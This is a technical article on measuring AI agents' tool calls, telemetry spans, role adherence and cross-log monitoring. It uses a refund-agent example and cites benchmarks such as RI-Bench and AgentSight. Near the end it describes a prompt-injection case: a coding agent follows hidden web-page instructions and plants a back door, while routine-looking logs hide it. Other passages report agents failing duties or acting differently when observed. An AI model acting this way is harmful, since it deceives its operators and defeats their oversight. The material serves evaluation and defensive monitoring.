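The text-only setup helped most of the Qwen models about as much as the hint did, or more, but Llama-3.2 scored lower with it than in the native setup. Tang and Zheng attribute this to Llama's native support for structured calls, which the text-only setup doesn't use. No single setup gave every model its best score, so changing the instructions could change which of two models scores higher. Tang and Zheng recommend one fixed setup for comparing models, but a shop that wants to know which complete system works better can configure each model separately, provided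 it reports the configuration.

Gemma-3-4B typically made one valid call and then stopped responding. Its perfect score excludes the half of its turns that had no response. Counting those turns as failures would halve the score.

### Counting turns or episodes

The smallest Qwen model scored 85 per cent when Tang and Zheng pooled all its text-only turns, but 34 per cent when they gave each episode equal weight. It failed within one or two turns in seven of the eight episodes, and repeated valid calls for 41 turns in the other.

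Some invented counts show how this can happen. Suppose that all 41 calls in the long episode are valid. In three of the short episodes, the model makes one valid call in two turns. In the other four, it makes no valid calls in a total of five turns. The two scores are

pooled = (41 + 3) / (41 + 6 + 5) = 44/52 ≈ 85%

per episode = (1 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 8 ≈ 31%

The long episode contains 79 per cent of the turns, so it largely determines the pooled score, but it has only an eighth of the weight in the per-episode score.

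Pooling can also lower a score. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 38 per cent per episode in the native setup and 24 per cent when calls were pooled. The pooled figure still helps estimate what share of incoming calls a parser can read. To estimate how many customers will have trouble, the shop should weight each refund equally, however many calls it takes. Neither figure measures success, since an agent could look up order 4417 in 41 valid calls without issuing a refund.

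Eight episodes are too few for a precise estimate. To measure the uncertainty, Tang and Zheng randomly drew eight episodes from the original eight, with repeats allowed, and averaged their scores. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the averages ran from 9 to 59 per cent. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so a margin of 10 points either way would require about 50 episodes, and 5 points about 200. The intervals for Phi-3-mini and Gemma-3-270m ran from 12 to 75 per cent, so we can't rank the three models from these results.

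In an earlier trial with three episodes per model, the results formed a clean curve, but the curve disappeared with eight episodes per model. Tang and Zheng therefore make no claim about whether larger models, or particular families, are better at calling tools. They also sampled at a temperature of 1, so episodes may differ because of random sampling as well as differences in the task.

Tang and Zheng repeated the experiment on two other tasks, and Ollama refused the same models both times. The scores varied more between tasks. On a task that involved tracing calculations through several program files, Llama-3.2 scored 12 per cent with the text-only setup, but from only five turns. They compare this with 60 per cent on the first task, but that figure comes from the native setup, and the text-only score was 44 per cent. On six problems from HumanEval, a common programming test, Llama-3.2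 produced a valid text-only call every time, so its difficulty with these calls may depend on the task.

### Calls that the server forces

Guided decoding can prevent almost all malformed calls. Tang and Zheng restricted the models' output to a JSON format in which the tool's name had to come from the permitted list. On a single step, each of the nine local models then made a valid call in all eight trials.

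In full episodes, the restriction also left the models unable to stop, because every turn had to contain a tool call. The weaker models looped for 600 to 900 turns, and the smallest Qwen model reached 869 before Tang and Zheng ended the run.

If the server requires a tool call on every turn, a valid call is very weak evidence that the agent needed a tool. For example, a shop's agent that should have asked the customer for a photo would have to call `get_order`, `check_policy` or `issue_refund` instead. The operator should log whether the server enforced a format and whether it allowed an ordinary reply, because the saved call doesn't show either.

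### The refund call as a span

Programs from different companies may record the same call under different field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common field names for calls to models and tools, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents.

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes | Recorded only if the operator opts in |
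|---|---|---|---|
| Model call, for example `chat` | One request to a model | Provider, model requested, model named in the response, response ID, temperature, reason for stopping, token counts | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Agent name, ID and version, conversation ID, token counts | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | One execution of a tool | Tool name, type and description, call ID, type of error | Arguments, result |

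With full instrumentation, which is the code that creates the spans, the coffee machine refund would produce eight: one for the agent's run, four for the calls to the model and three for the tools. The span for the payment might look like this, with invented IDs and times:

```
name:            execute_tool issue_refund
kind:            INTERNAL
trace ID:        5b8efff798038103d269b633813fc60c
span ID:         eee19b7ec3c1b174
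parent span ID:  a2fb4a1d1a96d312
start:           2026-10-06 14:02:11.310
end:             2026-10-06 14:02:11.722
status:          Unset
attributes:
  gen_ai.operation.name:       execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name:            issue_refund
  gen_ai.tool.type:            function
  gen_ai.tool.call.id:         call_0003
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments:  {"order_id": 4417, "amount": 129}
  gen_ai.tool.call.result:     {"status": "accepted"}
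```

All eight spans share the trace ID, and the parent ID identifies the span for the agent's run. The call ID also appears in the model's response, so the shop can match the request to its execution. The type "function" means the operator's own program ran the tool.

The span is evidence that the harness ran `issue_refund` with these arguments and that the function returned "accepted" after 412 milliseconds. The payment service may have put the refund in a queue and could still reject it an hour later, which wouldn't change the span.

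An unset status means only that the instrumentation recorded no error. Some functions catch errors and return them as ordinary results, so the model can read them and try again. If `issue_refund` did this, a failed refund could have an unset status and the result "card closed". The shop would have to define failure for each tool and check the result as well as the status.

### What the span leaves out by default

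The last two lines of the example are missing unless the shop opts in to recording them. OpenTelemetry advises against recording messages and instructions by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data, and it also makes recording tool arguments and results optional. With the default settings, the shop could see that its agent had run `issue_refund` at 14:02, but not the order or the amount. A successful refund and a failed one that returned its error as text could leave nearly identical spans.

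Operators who want the content can store it on the spans, which suits test systems and low volumes. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. Staff who investigate slow requests could then use the spans without access to customers' messages. The shop could also add the order number to the span as a custom attribute, which would identify the refund without exposing the conversation.

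The recorded content may differ from what the model received, because instrumentation can let operators filter messages, shorten them, or run their own code on them before saving. If that code replaces card numbers with asterisks, the span contains the asterisks. This is sensible for privacy, but the shop can't replay the run exactly from the edited text. The conventions also advise against recording tool definitions by default because of their size, so the shop may need to store them separately and note which version each run used.

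A tool call can happen without leaving a span in the record, because many operators keep only a sample of their traces and uninstrumented code produces no spans. OpenTelemetry notes that applications often run tools directly, and it encourages their developers to add the spans by hand. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a 2026 post on the OpenTelemetry blog, explains that someone has to find where to add instrumentation in each agent framework's code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. Until a shop has checked that every route to `issue_refund` creates a span, it can't treat a missing span as proof that no refund took place. Operating-system records can sometimes reveal activity that no span covers.

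### Whether the conventions are stable

Reports conflict on whether these names are final. Business Tech Navigator reports that the OpenTelemetry group responsible has released a stable specification, but the project's own pages don't support this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, an overview from before the conventions moved to their own repository, labels them "Development" and says the transition plan will be updated before they become stable. The project's notice, *Moved*, now directs readers to the new repository.

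In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) dates the move to June and reports that on 21 August the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports these records. An undated copy of the repository's front page also lists no releases. Whoever reported a stable version may have mistaken the move for a release.

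The field names have changed several times. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A dashboard that searched for the old name would find no new model calls after an upgrade, and staff might think the agent had stopped working.

To ease the change of names, OpenTelemetry asks that instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier keep using the old names until the operator selects the new ones in a setting. Two programs run by the same operator may therefore use different names for the same thing. The operator should pin the version of each instrumentation library, store that version with the records, and test searches before upgrading.

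### Tools that run on the provider's side

The shop can log `issue_refund` because its own harness runs it. The shop has less evidence when the provider runs a tool such as web search, or when the tool belongs to a third company. OpenTelemetry's conventions record part of this distinction in the `gen_ai.tool.type` field. A "function" runs on the operator's side, and an "extension" runs on the agent's side, which may be a provider's server.

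| Evidence | Tool run by the harness | Tool run by the provider | Tool on another company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The operator's own | May be hidden | As that server supplied it |
| Arguments | Exact | As the provider reports them | Exact, as the harness sent them |
| Execution | The operator can log every step | The provider's account | The time between request and reply |
| Result | Everything the function returned | Whatever the provider passes on | Everything the server returned |

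When the provider runs a web search, it does the parsing, validation and execution on its own machines. If the search returned ten pages and the provider's software removed seven before passing the rest to the model, the operator might see only three and have no way to discover the others. The operator also has no separate timing for the search, only for the whole response.

Instrumentation can turn the provider's report of a tool call into an `execute_tool` span. The span would have the same format as the one for `issue_refund`, but the operator did not observe the execution it describes. An operator should mark such spans, for example with an attribute that names the source of the information.

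The shop can check an occasional tool call itself. If the provider's tool can open web pages, the shop could publish a page at a new, unguessable address, put a random code on it and ask the agent to read the code. A correct answer and a visit in the shop's web server log would together show that the tool had fetched the page. This confirms only that one fetch, and the shop still has to trust the provider for the rest of its tool records.

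### Tools on remote servers

Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting harnesses to tool servers. For example, a courier company could run an MCP server with a tool for tracking parcels. The shop's harness would get the tool's definition from the server, pass it to the model and forward the model's calls to the server.

The harness sends the arguments and receives the result, so the shop can record both exactly, but it can't see how the courier's server produced the result. If the tool returns "delivered undamaged", the span establishes that the server returned those words, but the server may have read the wrong parcel's record.

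The courier can also change the tool's description without telling the shop. The description is part of the model's context, so a change could make the agent call the tool more often or with different arguments. If the harness saves a hash of every definition it receives, the shop can detect such changes. The harness should also save the text so the shop can see what changed.

OpenTelemetry added MCP conventions in version 1.39, according to Greptime. Wang says they define a span for the harness's side of a call and another for the server's side, a duration for each, and a way to pass the trace ID between the two. If the shop's span lasted 900 milliseconds and the courier's lasted 150, the other 750 milliseconds passed on the network, in queues or in the software at either end. The shop can make this comparison only if the courier records and shares its spans. Wang notes that not every MCP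 program produces these records.

One MCP call can also appear twice in the shop's own trace, because both the agent framework and the MCP software may create a span for it. If `issue_refund` ran on an MCP server, a report that counted these spans could show two refunds for order 4417. Counting distinct call IDs would avoid the double count if both spans include the ID.

An entire agent can run on another company's servers. OpenTelemetry assigns the span for such a run the kind `CLIENT`, and uses `INTERNAL` for an agent that runs inside the operator's own program. Even if the remote agent called ten tools, the operator may have only one span, with a start, an end and a final answer.

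### When the reply is lost

A recorded failure can also be ambiguous when the tool is remote. Suppose the harness sends the refund request to the payment service, waits 30 seconds and records a timeout. The request may never have arrived, or the reply may have been lost after the service paid the 129 dollars. The span looks the same in both cases, and if the harness tries again, the customer may receive 258 dollars.

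Payment services often let the sender attach a unique key to each request, and they ignore a second request with the same key. The shop could generate the key from the order and the approved claim, so a retry can't cause a second payment. It could then look up the key in the payment service's records to find out what happened to the first request.

The shop can use the same records to measure how accurate its tool log is. Suppose that in one month the log lists 1,000 refunds as successful, and the payment service completed 994 of them. The service also completed four refunds that the log lists as timeouts and three that are missing from the log. Then 0.6 per cent of the refunds logged as successful were never paid, and 0.7 per cent of the 1,001 refunds that the service paid were logged as timeouts or not logged at all.

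## Can an operator measure whether an agent keeps to its role?

An operator can confirm from the payment service's records that the shop's agent refunded 129 dollars for order 4417. The agent's role also includes applying the refund policy and telling the customer about any conditions on the refund, but the records don't show whether it did either.

The text of a role is easy to observe. An operator can store every version of the system prompt, compare versions line by line, and use a hash to confirm that the prompt hasn't changed. Role behaviour is what the agent does over many runs, and the operator has to estimate it from a sample. This behaviour can differ from what the text prescribes. *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that models assigned to act as advocates when analysing political statements checked the facts instead, regardless of where the instruction appeared in the prompt or how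 it was worded.

### Turning a role into test items

To measure whether the agent keeps to its role, the shop first has to split the role into items that a run can pass or fail. The table does this for the refund agent, with a few duties added to the original prompt. A judge here is a person or a model that reads the run and decides whether it passes an item.

| Item | Kind | Evidence | Checked by |
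|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing above 200 dollars without a human's approval | Permitted action | Payments and approvals | Rule |
| Call `check_policy` before `issue_refund` | Duty | Order of the tool calls | Rule |
| Decide as the policy requires | Duty | The claim, the policy and the decision | Judge, or a test that changes the policy |
| Get the customer's agreement before offering store credit instead of money | Duty | The conversation | Judge |
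| Tell the customer about any conditions | Duty | The policy and the agent's messages | Judge |
| Keep replies under 150 words | Manner | Word count | Rule |
| Stay polite when the customer is angry | Manner | The conversation | Judge |

A rule gives the same result every time, but it can use only what the log records in a fixed form. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that whether an agent follows a company's policy often depends on the dialogue, such as whether the customer confirmed a change and what the agent had looked up beforehand. The arguments of `issue_refund` would be the same whether or not the customer had agreed.

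Items that need a judge also need a definition of a breach. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) describes a role as a set of principles, each with criteria for full adherence, a partial violation and a clear breach. For a tutor that must protect academic integrity, giving hints is adherence and handing over the complete solution is a clear breach. The shop could count leaving out a condition as a clear breach, and mentioning "some conditions" without naming them as a partial violation.

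### Testing duties by changing the input

Some duties can't be checked from a single run. If three agents recommend refusing a claim and a fourth makes the final decision to refuse, the fourth may have weighed their arguments or merely counted them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, deal with this by changing the material the deciding agent receives and keeping the case the same. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, gives eight models the senior role in three institutions:

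- In peer review at a machine learning conference, the senior agents must weigh the reviewers' arguments. The test gives them three vague reviews that argue against the conference's real decision on a paper and one specific review that supports it. The agents fail if their decision follows the three.
- In the US Supreme Court, a judge must verify what the lawyers claim. The test puts a false procedural fact into one side's argument and leaves the case record correct. The judge fails by stating the false fact as true.
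- In a UK parliamentary inquiry, a committee chair must relay evidence along with its limits. The test attaches two limitations, such as a small sample, to a witness's claim. The chair fails by citing the claim with neither.

The judges repeated the false fact in only 2.9 per cent of rulings. When the prompt gave only the role's title and task, the peer-review agents followed the vague majority in 48 per cent of cases, and the committee chairs dropped both limitations from 47 per cent of the claims they cited. Adding the role's duties to the prompt lowered these rates to 28 and 33 per cent.

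The 48 per cent overstates the failure, because an agent could ignore the reviews and still side with the majority after reading the paper. Xie and colleagues therefore ran the agents on the papers alone, and the agents disagreed with the real decision 31 per cent of the time. The reviews account for the other 17 points or so. When the duties were listed, this excess disappeared, and the agents followed the majority slightly less often than their own reading of the papers would predict.

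When the majority wrote the specific reviews and supported the real decision, the agents agreed with it 99 per cent of the time under the short prompt and 91 per cent under the longer one. Telling an agent to think independently may make it disagree more often with good advice as well as bad.

The figure for the court could also be low because these are real Supreme Court cases, and a model that remembered one from its training wouldn't need to check the record.

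The shop could test its own agent in the same way by disconnecting the payment tool and running the same claim under two policies, one that covers cracked tanks and one that excludes them. If the agent calls `check_policy` and then tries to pay in both runs, it has followed the rule about the order of calls but failed in its duty to pay only the claims that the policy covers.

### How far to trust the judge

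The usual way to test a judge is to have people label some of the same runs and compare the labels. Simple agreement can flatter the judge when breaches are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a staff member and a model each read the same 100 conversations and flag ten as impolite, but only five of their choices match. They agree on those five and on 85 polite conversations, or 90 per cent of the total. If each had picked ten conversations at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

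*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents. Human annotators who applied it agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. A model that applied the same taxonomy was 94 per cent accurate, but its kappa was 0.77. The model's two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement.

Kappa also depends on how finely the categories divide the runs. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) sorted agents' replies on internet forums into four classes and got a kappa of 0.438. Merging "escalation" into "substantive reply" raised it to 0.818, although the judge had not improved. If the shop merged "passed to a human" with "paid", its judges would probably agree more often too, but the shop could no longer tell whether the agent respected the 200-dollar limit. *MAESTRO*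 (2026) found that model judges given the same inputs and definitions could still disagree about the detailed cause of a failure.

RI-Bench shows how much a reported failure rate can depend on who labels the outputs. Its model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.63 on court rulings and 0.68 on parliamentary reports. But in 15 sampled rulings where the model judge had found the false fact, the majority confirmed the finding in only 5, so the true rate may be below 2.9 per cent. On the parliamentary reports, the model judge and the human majority both found that 47 per cent of cited claims had lost their limitations, while the individual annotators' figures ranged from 14 to 85 per cent. Xie and colleagues conclude that the measure can be used to compare models under one reading of the labels, but isn't an absolute rate.

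Replacing the judge with keyword rules would not have helped. On the court rulings, rules based on fixed text patterns matched the human majority in 3 of 84 cases.

If the shop knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the total. Suppose that the judge catches 80 per cent of real breaches, wrongly flags 5 per cent of proper conversations, and flags 8 per cent of last month's conversations. If p is the true share of breaches, then

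0.08 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p)

p = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

The true rate is 4 per cent, half the flagged rate. But if the judge wrongly flags 7 per cent of proper conversations instead of 5, the same 8 per cent flagged rate implies a true rate of only 1.4 per cent. The shop would need a large hand-labelled sample to tell whether the judge's error rate is 5 or 7 per cent.

### What repeated trials add

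An agent can keep to its role in one run and break it in the next, even on the same claim. Kang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all four trials. Their system adds a second agent that reads the dialogue and the policy and tells the first what to correct. On simulated airline tasks, the system raised this share by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

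The share of claims on which an agent passes all four trials can distinguish agents that have the same average. Suppose one agent breaks its role in a tenth of its runs, regardless of the claim, and another always breaks it on one claim in ten and never on the rest. Both keep to the role in 90 per cent of runs, but the first passes all four trials on about 66 per cent of claims (0.9⁴) and the second on 90 per cent. The second agent's fault is also easier to repair, because the shop can find the claims that cause it.

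Repeating a claim is no substitute for testing more claims. If the shop runs 50 claims four times each, it has 200 runs, but runs of the same claim tend to turn out alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 200 runs are worth

200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80

independent ones. For a precise average, 200 different claims would be better. For finding unstable behaviour, the repeats are necessary.

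### Personality file, operating rules and model

Once the shop can measure role behaviour, it can investigate which part of the system produces that behaviour. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. All of them used OpenClaw, an agent program that reads the agent's personality from one file and its operating rules from another. One agent kept the default settings. Of the other twelve, four had a different personality file, four had a different model, and four had different rules about autonomy and memory.

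The table shows the lowest and highest result in each group.

| What varied | Words per message | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9–261 | 0–23 | 3–33 | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 0–3 | 14–20 | 1–6 |
| Operating rules | 66–93 | 5–19 | 5–7 | 4–11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

The personality file had the largest effect on length and tone, and the operating rules had the largest effect on where the agents took part. But the size of each effect depends on how much the chosen settings differed. The personality file that produced an average of nine words included instructions to speak rarely, and a less extreme set of files would have produced a smaller effect.

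The design also can't separate an effect from chance, because each setting had only one agent and the results have no margins of error. In addition, the instruction that started each session reminded the personality agents to act according to their personality file and the rules agents to act according to their rules, but the agents with different models got neither reminder. The reminder may account for some of the personality file's apparent strength.

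All four measures describe the agent's manner, and they are crude because the list of disagreement phrases includes "but" and "actually". None of them tests whether the agent performs a duty or keeps to a limit. A shop could conclude from this study that a personality file is a good place to set an agent's tone, but the study gives no evidence that the file could keep refunds below 200 dollars.

### The same model in a shell and over the bare API

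The harness adds its own instructions and tool definitions, so a model given a role may behave differently in use than it did when tested without the harness. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness with the same model called directly through the API. The model played the author of a forum post that another user had challenged, and it could reply or decline to reply. The table shows how often it declined in each setup.

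| Access | Challenge visible | Challenge hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shell (Claude Code) | 51.3% | 20.0% | 31.3 points |
| Bare API | 40.5% | 35.4% | 5.1 points |

An operator who tested only over the API would have seen the model behave almost the same in the two situations. In the shell, the same model declined more often when the challenge was visible and much less often when it was hidden. Zhang and colleagues reparsed the replies with different software, and neither gap changed by more than about 0.1 points.

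The two conditions differ in more than visibility. The prompt for the hidden condition also leaves out the text of the challenge and tells the model that it doesn't yet know what the other user wrote, so the model may have been reacting to the missing text. This weakens any conclusion about how models behave in public, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gap was six times as large in the shell.

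The shell doesn't always matter this much. On posts from a forum about building computers, Claude declined 7 per cent of challenges in the shell and 8 per cent over the API.

RI-Bench provides a second comparison of harnesses, using a small set of its hardest cases. Its overall score is the average share of cases in which the agent avoided the three failures. With the duties listed in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.16 higher in DeepSeek's own harness than in the one used for the main tests. With the short prompt, it scored 0.08 lower, which is within the margin of error. Switching harnesses changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 0.03, while rerunning it on the same cases in the same harness changed its score by 0.08 with one prompt and 0.12 with the other.

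A shop that compares two harnesses therefore has to run each of them more than once.

### When the role text is restored but the memory remains

An agent that keeps a memory can change without any edit to its role. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, sorts a long-running agent into five layers that can change and gives each a score for observability. The framework also scores how often a layer changes, how easily the change can be undone, and how strongly it affects later behaviour. These are combined into a "governance load":

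load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

| Layer | Observability | Influence | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description (role prompts, character files) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Training after pretraining | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Changes to the weights during use | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

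Tallam chose these values to illustrate the framework and did not measure them. The pattern in the table, where the most influential layers are the hardest to observe, comes from the chosen numbers and is not a finding. The single observability score also combines the ability to detect a change with the ability to tell how it will affect behavior. An operator that hosts its own model can detect any change to the weight files with a hash, but can't tell from the new weights what the agent will do differently. A hash can't detect changes in an agent's manner.

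Tallam also ran an experiment on GPT-4.1-mini. The original self-description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited one told it to be concise and decisive. While the edited version was in use, simulated users repeatedly asked for fast answers with few caveats, and the agent could store these exchanges in its memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memory.

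The agent answered five questions, such as what to do about an odd-looking payment just below the limit for manual review. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored from 1 to 7 how strongly each answer showed the edited manner. The average was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 with the edited text and the memory, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the text. The share of the shift that remained is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

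The experiment is small. A one-point change in the score of one of the five answers after the restoration would move the ratio by 0.04. The ratio also depends on which score one uses. The judge rated thoroughness at 7.0, 3.8 and 4.0 in the same three conditions, which gives a ratio of 0.94, while its ratings for a bias towards action give 0.65. The judge came from the same model family as the agent, and its ratings were not blind because it received the active self-description with each answer.

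The cause of the remaining shift is also uncertain. The stored exchanges contained explicit requests for speed, and an agent with the original text might follow such requests simply because users had made them. Without a comparison to an agent that had collected the same requests under the original text, an operator can't attribute the 0.68 to the earlier edit of the self-description.

In a second experiment, Tallam used embeddings instead of a judge to measure how far each answer's meaning was from that of the original agent's answer. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten tasks and a fixed memory of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. After the text was restored, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But editing the text without adding any memory moved the answers almost as far as the other changes did, and Tallam acknowledges that any change to the context might have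 this effect. The original agent's distance is zero only because each answer is compared with itself, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart two ordinary answers to the same question would be.

If the shop changes the refund agent's instructions and later restores the old file, the original and restored files will match, but the agent's memory may still contain notes from the weeks in between. Even if the ratios don't hold, the shop should save the memory along with the role text, and run the same test claims before the change and after the restoration.

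### Persona measures from activations

Operators who run the model themselves can also look for signs in its activations that the agent's manner has changed. Researchers introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. To build one for curtness, the shop would have the model answer the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be curt and once under an instruction to be patient. It would average the activations for each set of answers, then subtract the patient average from the curt one to get a direction. The position of a new activation along that direction gives a curtness score, which needs the same testing as a linear probe's score.

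The assistant axis, from 2026, applies the same idea to the model's whole character. This direction separates the model's usual assistant persona from the other characters it can play. If the score moved steadily away from the assistant end during a long conversation, the shop would have a reason to read that conversation.

Only self-hosting operators and model developers can calculate these scores, so API operators have to judge manner from the text.

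Even with full access, a persona score covers little of the refund agent's role. The agent could remain a patient, helpful assistant and still pay 300 dollars without asking anyone. For some roles, the score would even count correct behavior as a departure from the role, since an agent that plays the villain in a game is supposed to leave the assistant persona.

### Violations in teams of agents

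MAST suggests that agents with separate roles in a team rarely take over each other's work. In 1,642 recorded runs, Cemri and colleagues put violations of an assigned role at 1.5 per cent. An operator comparing its own team's rate with this figure should check that both rates use the same denominator, because one run can contain several failures.

MAST's overall kappa also says little about how well its annotators recognised this one rare failure.

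*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a much higher figure for a related category, labelling 1,379 of 3,211 failed runs (42.9 per cent) as "moderator or hierarchy failure". This doesn't contradict the lower figure, because the paper's percentage covers only runs that had already failed, each run could receive several labels, and the category concerns how a team is led, which is broader than whether an agent obeyed its role description.

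RI-Bench shows how a team of agents can fail in its roles without an obvious violation. In the peer-review test, one agent writes a recommendation and a second makes the final decision, both with access to the paper and all the reviews. With the short prompt, the second agent's decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 runs. Even when instructed to overrule a recommendation that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939 runs. Each agent produced the document its role called for, so a check for agents acting outside their roles would probably pass almost every run. But the second agent was included to provide independent review, and it provided hardly any.

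If one agent recommends refunds and a supervising agent approves them, the shop should plant some bad recommendations and count how many the supervisor rejects. A high approval rate on ordinary claims could mean that the first agent's recommendations are good or that the supervisor isn't checking them.

### A stable property or a summary of the sample

So far, the shop has a breach rate for each item on its list. Combining these rates into one number for how well the agent keeps to its role would be convenient. This makes sense if role-keeping is fairly stable, so that an agent that does well on some duties and in some situations will do well on others.

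In RI-Bench, a model's score on one duty only weakly predicts its score on another, though this is a rough test and eight models are too few to rule out a common factor. With the short prompt, Claude Opus 5 had the best result on both weighing and relaying, avoiding the failure in 80 per cent of cases on each. The correlation between these two scores is 0.66 across all eight models but falls to 0.29 without Opus. GLM-5.3 came last overall because it followed the vague majority in 71 per cent of cases, yet it avoided repeating the planted error in 95 per cent of rulings.

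Small changes in the situation can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues kept the forum posts the same and changed only the community's name in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to reply in 42.7 per cent of cases under one name and 97.7 per cent under another. A single rate for this model would depend mostly on which names the tester picked.

Ghate and colleagues try to cover the situations systematically. They sort users' messages into four kinds by what the user wants done and four by how the user goes about it. Each role has four principles, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. One model plays users designed to put pressure on a principle, another checks that they remain believable, and a third scores every reply. In 240 conversations per test, the method covered at least 89 per cent of the combinations for each of five roles and three models. When they asked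 a model to invent difficult users without giving it these combinations, the conversations covered only 39 to 69 per cent.

Failures were concentrated where the role required the agent to withhold help the user asked for, such as a complete homework solution. The refund agent's limits also require it to withhold help. Models also failed in different ways. A model playing an antagonist in a game must stay in character but respect signals that the player wants to stop. The open-weight models ignored those signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the character. A single adherence score would not distinguish these faults, although an operator would need opposite instructions to correct them.

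The grid finds weak spots, but it doesn't measure how often breaches occur in ordinary use. A combination counts as covered after one suitable message, and the search is designed to return to scenarios that have already caused violations. To get a rate for its own traffic, the shop has to weight each situation by how often it occurs there.

Suppose the refund agent breaks its role in 1 per cent of ordinary claims and 20 per cent of claims where the customer presses for an immediate answer. If 5 per cent of customers press for one, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per cent. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of claim would give 10.5 per cent for the same agent. If a product recall raised the share of customers who press for an immediate answer to 30 per cent, the rate in live use would rise to 6.7 per cent with no change in the model, the prompt or the harness. A shop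 that had recorded the two rates separately could have predicted this rise from the mix of customers, but with only the overall rate it might have wrongly suspected a change in the agent.

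## Can separate records be joined into an account of what happened?

Breach rates describe many runs, but when one refund goes wrong, the shop has to reconstruct that run, usually from several logs. The harness log contains the text sent to the model and the text it returned. The operating system can record which programs started, which files they opened and which network addresses they connected to. The courier, the payment service and the model's provider also keep logs, each with its own clock and identifiers.

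### Requests in one log, effects in another

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a fourth tool, `run_script`, so it can write short programs to read the courier's claim spreadsheets. The harness records that the agent called `run_script` and that the script finished after two seconds without an error. In those two seconds, the script could have opened any file its account can read and sent data to any address the firewall allows. The harness has no record of what the script did unless the script printed it.

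The kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files and the network, handled all of those actions. Its records might show that the script opened `claims.csv`, then `customers.db`, and then connected to an outside address. They don't contain the customer's message or the model's request, so an analyst can't tell from them whether the job required the customer database.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a semantic gap between an agent's intent and its actions. In its example, a programmer asks an agent to tidy up some code, but the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and inserts a back door instead. A monitor in the application records a successful "execute script" call, and a monitor in the operating system records a shell writing to a file, both of which are routine events for a coding agent.

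"Intent" here means only what the model wrote. A request to run a script is good evidence of what the model asked for, but any reason the model gave for the request has the same weaknesses as other written reasoning.

### How AgentSight connects them

AgentSight is an open-source program that collects both kinds of record from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a technology that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe. It works in five steps:

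1. It reads the model traffic. A harness encrypts its requests before they leave the machine, often through a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's read and write functions, where the text is not encrypted, and reassembles responses that arrive in pieces.
2. It records system events, such as a process starting another program, opening a file or connecting to a network address.
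3. It builds a tree of all the processes that descend from the agent and discards events from other programs before they leave the kernel.
4. It matches the system events to the model's responses.
5. It gives the matched log to a second language model, the observer, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The observer writes an assessment and a confidence score.

The matching relies on ancestry, timing and content. A process counts as the agent's if the agent or one of its descendants started it. An event is more likely to belong to a response if it follows within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if it contains a file name, web address or command from the response.

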